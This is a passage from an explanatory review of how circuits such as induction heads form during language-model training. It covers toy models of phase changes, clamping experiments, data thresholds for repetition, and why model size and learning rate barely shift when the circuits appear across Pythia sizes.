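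Measures closer to the weights look more gradual. In the two-layer model whose training Hoogland and colleagues divided into stages, the prefix-matching and in-context learning scores changed mostly between steps 8,500 and 17,000, again a doubling of the step count. K-composition estimates from the weights how strongly the induction heads' keys depend on the output of the previous-token heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* reports that it had already been rising since around step 2,000 and only sped up after step 8,500.

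### How smooth training can produce a jump

Slow growth followed by a sudden effect is what one should expect when two parts are useful only together. The simplest example has two adjustable numbers, a and b, whose product should equal 1. One can think of a as how strongly a previous-token head records the preceding word, and of b as how strongly a later head makes use of that record. The loss is

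L = (1 − ab)² / 2

Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to how much the change would reduce the loss. With very small steps, this gives

da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab)

The speed at which a grows is proportional to b, and the speed at which b grows is proportional to a. While both are small, neither has much reason to grow. If they start equal they stay equal, and their product s = ab obeys

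ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

The solution is a logistic curve, on which ln(s/(1 − s)) increases by 2 per unit of time. If a and b both start at 0.01, s starts at 0.0001 and the logarithm starts at −9.21. The logarithm is −2.20 when s reaches 10% and +2.20 when s reaches 90%. So s takes (9.21 − 2.20)/2, or about 3.5 time units, to reach 10%, and then 4.39/2, or about 2.2 time units, to go from 10% to 90%.

For comparison, fix b at 1 from the beginning and let a learn alone. Then da/dt = 1 − a, which is fastest at the very start:

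| Time | Product when both parts learn | Loss when both parts learn | Product when a learns alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.499 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.462 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.297 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.049 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

The single part has no plateau, but its rise from 10% to 90% takes the same time as the pair's, exactly ln 9 or about 2.2 time units. So the pair doesn't learn any faster once it gets going. It looks sudden only because of the wait beforehand. Even during the wait, s is multiplying by about seven per time unit, but it is too small to show.

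The wait is longer when a and b start smaller. If they start at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the wait grows from 3.5 to 8.1 units, while the rise still takes 2.2. The ratio t₉₀/t₁₀ falls from about 1.6 to about 1.3, so the same two-part system looks more abrupt.

Adding a third part has a much larger effect. If three numbers must reach a product of 1 and each starts at 0.01, how fast each one grows depends on the product of the other two, which starts at 0.0001. The wait is then about 98 time units, and the rise takes about 2.

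Real circuits differ from this example in at least two ways. Previous-token heads are useful by themselves, so one of the two parts can start forming before the other. Language models are also generally trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so small gradients slow learning less. Both differences should shorten the wait. The smeared-key experiments broadly fit the example, since the modified architecture supplies the first part with almost no learning needed and the phase change comes sooner.

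### Three parts behind one jump

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested this explanation in an actual transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model could not memorise them.

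The model soon reached 50% accuracy by learning to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, and it stayed at that level for a long time. Then induction heads formed and accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

To find out which parts were holding each other up, Singh and colleagues "clamped" some of them. From the first update onwards, they replaced a part's activations with those of a perfect version, and let the rest of the model learn around it. They did this in a model with a single active head in the second layer:

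| Supplied in perfect form | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 iterations |
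| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

"Matching" means that the induction head's query matches the right key, and "copying" means that the head turns the label it attends to into the right output. Singh and colleagues conclude that the jump comes from the combination of three subcircuits, each of which would develop smoothly by itself. The evidence that they would develop smoothly is direct for copying and good for matching. It is less direct for the previous-token step, because none of the clamps left only that step to be learned.

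When Singh and colleagues increased the number of possible labels, copying took longer to learn but matching did not, and the jump came later. Copying's effect was unexpected because earlier accounts had attributed the jump to two heads starting to work together and had assumed that copying was easy. Increasing the number of characters also delayed the jump, by slowing down matching. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason.

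The experiment also shows a limit of studying saved checkpoints. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary run, supplied perfect matching to each one afterwards, and measured how well the model could copy. Copying appeared to jump, but in the clamped run, where matching was perfect throughout, it improved smoothly. In the ordinary run, copying had been held back until the other parts developed. We therefore can't tell from a sudden rise in one head's score in Pythia whether that head is hard to learn or was held back by something else.

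*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) supports the idea that a few interacting quantities are enough. It reduces a small transformer to 19 parameters, three of which make up the induction head. Training only those three gave a learning curve very similar to that of training all 19, with slightly faster learning.

### Simpler solutions that come first

A plateau can also last longer because the model has found another solution that partly works. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences built from an alphabet of two or three symbols. The probability of each symbol depended only on the one before it. These probabilities were chosen at random for each sequence, so the model had to infer them from the sequence itself.

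The loss fell quickly, levelled off for a long time, then fell quickly again. On the plateau, the model predicted each symbol from how often it had occurred in the sequence so far. After the second fall, it used how often each symbol had followed the current one. This is a statistical form of the induction mechanism, in which the head attends to every symbol that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

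Edelman and colleagues then trained models on sequences in which the overall frequencies carried no information. These models learned much faster, without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. So the simpler solution had been slowing learning rather than helping it.

Their analysis of a simplified model explains why. The first update already pushes the second layer towards matching symbols correctly, but it mostly pushes the first layer to attend to the current symbol, which fits the frequency solution and doesn't help with induction. The first layer gets a clear push to attend to the previous symbol only at the second update, when the second layer is partly right. As in the two-part example, each part depends on the other, but here one part is also initially pushed in the wrong direction.

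The second layer learns first in the simplified model, but previous-token heads generally form first in language models trained on ordinary text, so the rest of the result may not apply to them. Language models also learn word frequencies early, but Edelman and colleagues leave open whether such simple solutions delay the formation of circuits in models trained on real text.

Chen and colleagues found competing solutions in BERT-style models trained on books and Wikipedia. In their ordinary runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, a 1.5-fold increase in step count. During that fall, grammatical attention jumped first, followed by grammatical accuracy.

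The researchers checked whether their choice of measurement had produced the two jumps. Both jumps remained when they measured the attention weight on the grammatically related word instead of whether a head attended most to it, and the relative probability of the grammatical sentence instead of the number of correct judgements. Both also remained when they replaced the step count with the size of the weights, the weights' distance from their starting point, or the length of the path the weights had travelled. Learning-rate warm-up had ended at step 10,000, well before the jumps.

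When Chen and colleagues penalised grammatical attention throughout training, the model began to improve in another way at about 6,000 steps, and its loss then fell much more gradually. It seems to have learned to use distant words without regard to grammar. A brief penalty made the jump earlier and larger. Longer penalties made it later and weaker, and with long enough ones it never appeared, even after the penalty ended. The shape of the curve therefore depends on what else the model has already learned. Chen and colleagues also mention that such jumps may result from poor training settings and disappear with better ones.

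### Several jumps, some of them hidden

Induction is a single skill with one final solution. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, studied a task that cannot be solved by copying. They gave a small two-layer transformer four items with their labels, followed by a new item to label. There were three possible labelling schemes, and the model had to work out from the examples which one applied. With one head per layer, it went through three phases:

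1. Accuracy levels off at 30% to 40%. Both layers attend to the new item and ignore the examples, so the model can only guess which scheme is in use.
2. Accuracy jumps to about 75%. The first layer now attends to the labels in the examples, but not to which item each belongs to. This helps because some labels make one scheme more likely than another.
3. Accuracy jumps to 100%. The first layer combines each item with its label, and the second layer reads the combined pairs.

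Each phase had a different circuit, and the attention patterns changed when the accuracy did. The last circuit was not a stronger version of the first. Part of what the first layer did in one phase had to disappear in the next.

When Minegishi and colleagues gave the model several heads per layer, different heads specialised in different circuits in parallel, and the jumps in accuracy became much less clear. The measures of the individual circuits still changed abruptly, so a smooth accuracy curve is poor evidence that the underlying circuits formed gradually.

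The same masking should be much stronger in a large language model, whose loss averages over a great many skills. It can also happen when researchers add up the scores of several heads. If five heads each appear suddenly but at different times, their sum rises in small steps, which look like a gradual increase when there are few checkpoints.

### The shapes of the known circuits

The next table sorts circuits and heads by how they form. A rise counts as fast if t₉₀ is at most about two or three times t₁₀.

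| Circuit or head | Shape | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Fast, after a flat stretch | Closely spaced checkpoints exist only for small models |
| Grammatical attention in BERT-style models | Fast, after a flat stretch | May depend on training settings |
| Previous-token heads | Probably fast in Pythia, but they go on strengthening in a two-layer model | Pythia's checkpoints are far apart around the rise |
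| Suppressing head for indirect objects | Attention changes fast, effect on the answer grows slowly | Followed closely in only two model sizes |
| Name-mover heads | Undecided | Published curves add up several heads |
| Greater-than circuit | Undecided | No dates for the MLPs that probably do most of the work |
| Subject-verb agreement | Answers improve early, circuit changes gradually | Checkpoints around the improvement are far apart |
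| Function vector heads | Gradual | Only eight checkpoints |
| Attention sinks | Gradual in Pythia-1B and OLMoE, undecided in OLMo 1B | Very wide gaps in OLMo 1B |

The suppressing head in Pythia-160M illustrates why a circuit's formation may have no single shape. Dahiya and Blondin found that the head's attention jumped between steps 2,000 and 3,000. That jump has a ratio of at most 1.5, about as abrupt as anything in Pythia, but the head's effect on the name's logit took far longer to reach full strength.

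Similarly, Pythia-1B's answers on agreement improved over at most a fourfold increase in training text, while the circuit behind them kept shrinking for much longer. The behavioural score counted a pair of sentences only if the model got both right, so some of the score's steep rise may come from the all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues warned about.

Pythia's checkpoints, though widely spaced, can show whether a head forms quickly. From step 256 onwards, each is at most about twice as far into training as the one before. If a head's score is near zero at one checkpoint and near its final value at the next, its rise has a ratio of at most about two, which counts as fast by the table's standard. A separate curve for each name-mover head in each model could therefore show whether these heads form abruptly or gradually. The range of 2 to 8 billion tokens can't show this, because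 it describes when the heads appear across several models, not how long any one of them takes to form.

The length of the transition also varies for induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues found a steeper rise with longer contexts, so the abruptness of even the best-studied jump depends partly on the training setup.

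## Why model size might make little difference

Larger language models generally learn more from the same text. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured this on about 10 million tokens of test text. Across the six smallest Pythia models compared, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the average loss by about 17%. All these models train on the same amount of text, so a larger model reaches a smaller one's final loss after less text. Yet the amount of text a model needs to form induction heads barely changes with size, although one would expect larger models to need less.

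The average loss is a poor guide to when a simple circuit forms. In the same measurements, losses close to zero were by far the most common, but most of the average came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, which the model had given a probability of about 3% or less. Once a model has induction heads, a token that it can copy from earlier in the text is unlikely to have such a high loss. In Anthropic's models too, most of the benefit of size came within the first ten tokens of a passage, before there was much to copy.

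A larger model can therefore have a much lower loss without learning to copy any sooner. This resolves the apparent contradiction, but it doesn't explain what determines when models learn to copy, or why extra parameters don't make them learn it earlier.

### Skills in order of usefulness

Michaud and colleagues propose that a network learns a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta. Their model makes three assumptions:

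1. Each quantum is either learned or not, and the loss depends on which ones the network has.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful first.
3. Usefulness follows a power law, so that the kth quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

Copying repeated text would come early in such a list. When Michaud and colleagues sorted the smallest Pythia model's predictions by skill, they left out those that induction could solve, partly because there were so many.

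These assumptions fix an order but no dates. For dates, the model needs a rule for how long each quantum takes, and for size it needs a rule for how many quanta fit:

steps to learn quantum k = T × k^(α+1)

number of quanta that fit = N / C

T is the number of steps needed to learn the first quantum, N is the number of parameters in the network, and C is the number of parameters each quantum takes up. N appears only in the second formula. A larger network has room for more quanta, but this form of the model predicts that two networks of different sizes learn a quantum at the same step if both have room for it.

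The prediction depends on T being the same at every size. If T were half as large in a bigger network, that network would learn every skill in half the time, in the same order. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks learn more efficiently in practice, which their model leaves out. With a constant T, two networks with spare capacity would have identical learning curves, whereas larger Pythia models generally go through the early word-frequency and word-sequence phases sooner. Frequency of use is therefore a reasonable explanation for why networks of different sizes learn skills in the same order, but it doesn't by itself explain why they would learn them at the same time.

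The link between how often a subtask appears and when it is learned holds approximately on artificial data. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Some subtasks appeared far more often than others. The networks learned the common ones first, each after a plateau, but a subtask that was ten times rarer took only about 6.5 times as long to learn.

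In language models, the link between how often a circuit helps with predictions and when it forms is mostly untested. Function vector heads appear in Pythia after about sixteen times as much training text as induction heads. If frequency alone determined when they form, function vector heads would help with about a sixteenth as many predictions as induction heads, but no one has measured whether they do.

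Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training passages that contained a repeated word pair and found no significant change in when induction heads formed. This counts against a simple proportion between the amount of repetition and the formation time. Heads did tend to form earlier with more repetition, as expected (correlation −0.64), so there may be a real effect that was too small to establish with so few runs. But when only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

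### How much repetition the text must contain

That failure suggests a threshold. Aoyama and colleagues looked for one in the 60 models they trained on artificial text, where they controlled two properties:

- frequency, the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context
- reliability, the share of these recurring tokens that are followed by the same token as before

In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are recurrences, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four, A and E, are followed by the same token as the first time, so the reliability is 0.5.

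Each model had two layers and a context of 64 tokens. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to the final prefix-matching score of the best head in each:

score = σ(4.299 × (0.472 ln F + 1.251 ln R + 2.322))

F is the frequency, R is the reliability, and σ is the sigmoid function. The score reaches 0.5 when R = 0.156 × F^(−0.378), which gives these combinations:

| Frequency | Reliability needed for a score of 0.5 |
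|---|---|
| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 16% |

If reliability halves, the text needs about six times the frequency to compensate. Text with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90% produced induction heads, but text with a frequency of 90% and a reliability of 10% did not, even though both contain the same number of repeated pairs. This makes sense because a head that copied the earlier continuation would be wrong nine times out of ten in the text with 10% reliability.

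Close to the boundary, other features of the text determined whether heads formed. In an experiment with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, heads formed only when the text had a few very common words and many rare ones, as real language does, and when words fell into categories whose members had similar continuations.

If the boundary depends on the text, then a model of any size can form induction heads if and only if copying helps predict that text. Pythia's training text, the Pile, seems to be well above the minimum. Aoyama and colleagues measured an average frequency of 67% and a reliability of 54% in 1,024-token passages from the Pile, tokenized with GPT-2's tokenizer. At that frequency, the formula requires a reliability of only about 18%.

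The formula doesn't transfer exactly to real text, however. In passages of this length, the web text in the GPT-2 runs had a frequency of 46% and a reliability of 14%, yet the heads formed even though the formula requires a reliability of 21%. The averages may be misleading because the artificial text had the same target reliability for every token, while in real text some recurring tokens, such as the pieces of a name, are probably much more predictable than the rest.

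These experiments also tested only whether induction heads formed, and only in models of one size. They help explain why all the Pythia models have induction heads, but not why the heads would form at the same time in models of different sizes.

### Parts that wait for one another

A larger model has more attention heads, so it is more likely that some of them start with weights that favor a given circuit. But if the parts of a circuit can only grow together, the extra heads make the circuit form only slightly sooner.

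In the earlier example, two adjustable numbers both started at 0.01, and their product took about 3.5 time units to reach 10% of its final value. If a larger model has eight such pairs and their products add up, the total starts at 0.0008 instead of 0.0001 and reaches 10% after about 2.5 time units.

Pythia-410M has eight times as many attention heads as Pythia-70M, and in this calculation that difference shortens the wait by 30%. Early growth is exponential, so starting eight times higher shortens the wait by a fixed amount, (ln 8)/2, or about one unit of time. If the parts started at 0.0001 instead, the wait would be 8.1 units and the reduction only 13%. Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to show a reduction of either size.

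In real transformers, extra heads may even slow learning slightly. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained small transformers on sequences of random vectors in which only one vector, marked as relevant, determined the answer. The loss stayed on a plateau until the model learned to attend to that vector. When they varied the number of heads and layers, they found

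plateau length ∝ heads^0.16 × layers^0.06

By this formula, a model with eight times as many heads stays on the plateau about 40% longer. The effect is small, as in the example, but it goes in the opposite direction. The researchers used the same learning rate for every size, so a better-chosen rate might have removed the delay. Their task also needs only one attention pattern, while induction needs two.

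A network may also have to learn whole skills in sequence. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantization model with a "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another. With optimisers that rescale the gradients, as Adam does, the Domino network learns the nth skill after a total time proportional to n. A skill comes late in the quantization model because it is rarely useful, and in the Domino model because the network has to learn others first. Michaud and colleagues also think that skills may depend on one another.

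The evidence that whole skills must wait for one another is mixed. Models sometimes learn a composite task before one of its components, and the model that Şahin and colleagues trained with little reward for induction still learned from examples in its prompt. Even if skills form in a fixed order, a larger model might move through that order faster. There is a stronger case that waiting limits speed within a single circuit, where one part has no useful input until another exists.

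### What the theory of induction heads predicts

Two mathematical treatments derive how long a model must wait, and model size appears in neither result. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat and colleagues study a two-layer model that reads N pairs of an item and a label, then one of the items again, and has to give its label. Three numbers describe the induction head, and they grow in a fixed order:

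1. The output step comes first. Untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context, in which the right label has a weight of about 1/N. Copying this average to the output helps a little, so the step develops in a time proportional to N.
2. The matching step comes next. It relies on the first layer to connect each label with its item, but the first layer is still untrained and passes on only a weak trace of the item, again of order 1/N. The two dilutions multiply, so this step takes a time proportional to N².
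3. The step that attends to the preceding item comes last. By then, the rest of the circuit is in place, and the signal is strong.

The whole circuit therefore takes time proportional to N² to form. Doubling the number of pairs quadruples that time, at least when N is large.

Muşat and colleagues also prove that the weights of this model can vary in only 19 independent ways during training, however wide the model is. A wider model has more weights, but they move together along the same path. This is the nearest thing to a proof that size doesn't matter, but it applies only to a model with one head per layer, whose weights all start at exactly zero and which trains on the entire data distribution at every step. The parts of the circuit also form in a different order than in ordinary language models, where previous-token heads generally form first.

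Zucchet and colleagues derive a similar result for a simpler model that must find one relevant token among T. While attention is spread evenly, the relevant token contributes only 1/T of the attention output, so the output weights learn slowly. Attention can't improve until those weights have begun to grow, and after that each speeds up the other. The delay before this speedup is roughly proportional to T × √d, where d is the number of values in each token's vector. If the relevant token appears B times, T/B replaces T.

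They then trained four-layer transformers on a task like Muşat's, with random letters for items and labels. The number of steps before accuracy reached 5% followed

steps = 0.55 × V^0.79 × N^2.25

where V is the number of different tokens. Doubling the number of pairs makes the wait about 4.8 times as long, close to the fourfold increase that Muşat and colleagues derive. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent is so high because the model has to learn two attention patterns jointly. Both patterns appeared at the same time, in a single jump.

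### Why longer contexts have opposite effects

In both treatments, a longer context delays the circuit. In the GPT-2 runs of Aoyama and colleagues, it brought induction heads forward, at least when they counted update steps. They see no contradiction, because lengthening the context of a language model does three things at once:

- It puts more text into each update.
- It increases the number of repeated word pairs. In their web text, the frequency rises from 17% in passages of 64 tokens to 46% in passages of 1,024, and the reliability from 7% to 14%.
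- It makes the right position harder to find among more alternatives.

The third effect dominates in the artificial tasks. Each sequence has only one answer to predict, so a longer sequence adds distractors but no more predictions to learn from. In ordinary text, the model predicts a token at every position, so a context of 1,024 tokens gives it sixteen times as many predictions per sequence as a context of 64.

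Under the formula with T/B, repetition could cancel the delay. If a passage twice as long contains the relevant pair twice as often, T/B stays the same, and so does the wait. Muşat and colleagues similarly suggest that clustered repetitions shorten the effective context. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, repetition within a sequence made learning up to four times faster, but too much repetition led the model to predict the most frequent label instead of the correct one.

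Part of the disagreement also comes from whether the time of formation is measured in steps or tokens. When it is measured in tokens, a longer context delays the circuit in both kinds of experiment, though the delay is much smaller with ordinary text.

Every Pythia model has the same context length and trains on the same text, so these factors don't make circuits form at different times in models of different sizes.

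### Learning rates that fall as models grow

EleutherAI's training setup may also help explain why circuits form at the same point in training across Pythia model sizes. The 70M model's peak learning rate is about eight times that of the 6.9B model. Induction heads form while the learning rate is still warming up or soon after it peaks, so neither model has spent long at its peak rate by then.

Suppose first that a lower learning rate only slows learning. With Adam, the size of each change to a weight is roughly proportional to the learning rate. If the rate rises steadily from zero to a peak r, the total distance a weight can move by step t is proportional to r × t². A model with an eighth of the peak rate therefore needs about √8, or 2.8, times as many steps to cover the same distance. If circuits form at the same step in both models despite the larger model's lower rate, the larger model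 would form them almost three times as early if it had the smaller model's rate.

After warm-up, the distance grows in proportion to r × t, and the handicap approaches the full factor of eight. It should therefore affect circuits more if they form later. The slower progress of the 6.9B and 12B models on indirect objects is consistent with this.

But a wider model may need a lower rate just to learn at the same speed. Each output of a layer is a sum over all the numbers in the vector it reads. If the vector is twice as long and every weight moves by the same amount in a helpful direction, the output changes twice as much. Dividing the learning rate by the width compensates for this. The figures that Biderman and colleagues list come surprisingly close to that rule:

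| Model | Vector length | Peak learning rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 512 | 0.00100 | 0.51 |
| 160M | 768 | 0.00060 | 0.46 |
| 410M | 1,024 | 0.00030 | 0.31 |
| 1B | 2,048 | 0.00030 | 0.61 |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 0.00020 | 0.41 |
| 2.8B | 2,560 | 0.00016 | 0.41 |
| 6.9B | 4,096 | 0.00012 | 0.49 |
| 12B | 5,120 | 0.00012 | 0.61 |

Across these models, the vector length varies tenfold, but its product with the learning rate varies only twofold. If that product determines how fast a model's outputs change, the outputs of all these models change at similar speeds, and the choice of learning rates may explain why circuits form at similar points in training. A suite with one learning rate for every size might then show a clear effect of size.

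The other experiments don't settle which account is right. Aoyama and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0005 for all three of their GPT-2 sizes, but those models differ mainly in depth, from 2 layers to 24. Their vectors have 768, 1,024 and 1,024 numbers, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of width. Zucchet and colleagues widened their networks by adding heads while keeping the learning rate fixed, and learning became slightly slower. That is evidence against a large hidden advantage for wide models, though only on their artificial task.

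### Abilities that do depend on size

Biderman and colleagues report that Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters were more accurate on tasks whose key terms were more common in the training text, but only after step 65,000, or about 136 billion tokens. Smaller models largely lacked this correlation throughout training.

A fact differs from an induction circuit in two ways that could explain this. An induction circuit is useful in almost every document, and its two heads can apply the same copying rule to any word. A fact about one person is useful only when that person comes up, and the model has to store each fact separately. In the quantization model, facts are far down the list of things to learn, and a small network runs out of capacity before it learns them. Size then determines how much of the list a model learns, even if models of all sizes learn the first items at the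 same speed.

The measurement may also explain part of the result. A model that answers hardly any questions correctly can't do much better on common terms than on rare ones. Small models and early checkpoints might therefore show no correlation because their accuracy is too low, even if their knowledge of common facts is gradually improving.

For some abilities, capacity can't be the whole explanation. The 1B version of OLMo 2 eventually learned to withhold a label when none had recurred in the prompt, so it had enough capacity for the skill, but it needed far more training text than the 7B version.

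Size may instead matter only up to a threshold that depends on the ability. In Tigges and colleagues' results, the threshold was about 70M parameters for gendered pronouns and 160M for greater-than. A smaller model may have too few parameters to learn the task quickly. Once a model is past the threshold, its learning speed could be limited by the training text and by how parts of the circuit depend on one another, so more parameters would no longer help. The threshold would have to be much higher for facts, but nearly all the models may already be past it for the simple tasks in most circuit studies.
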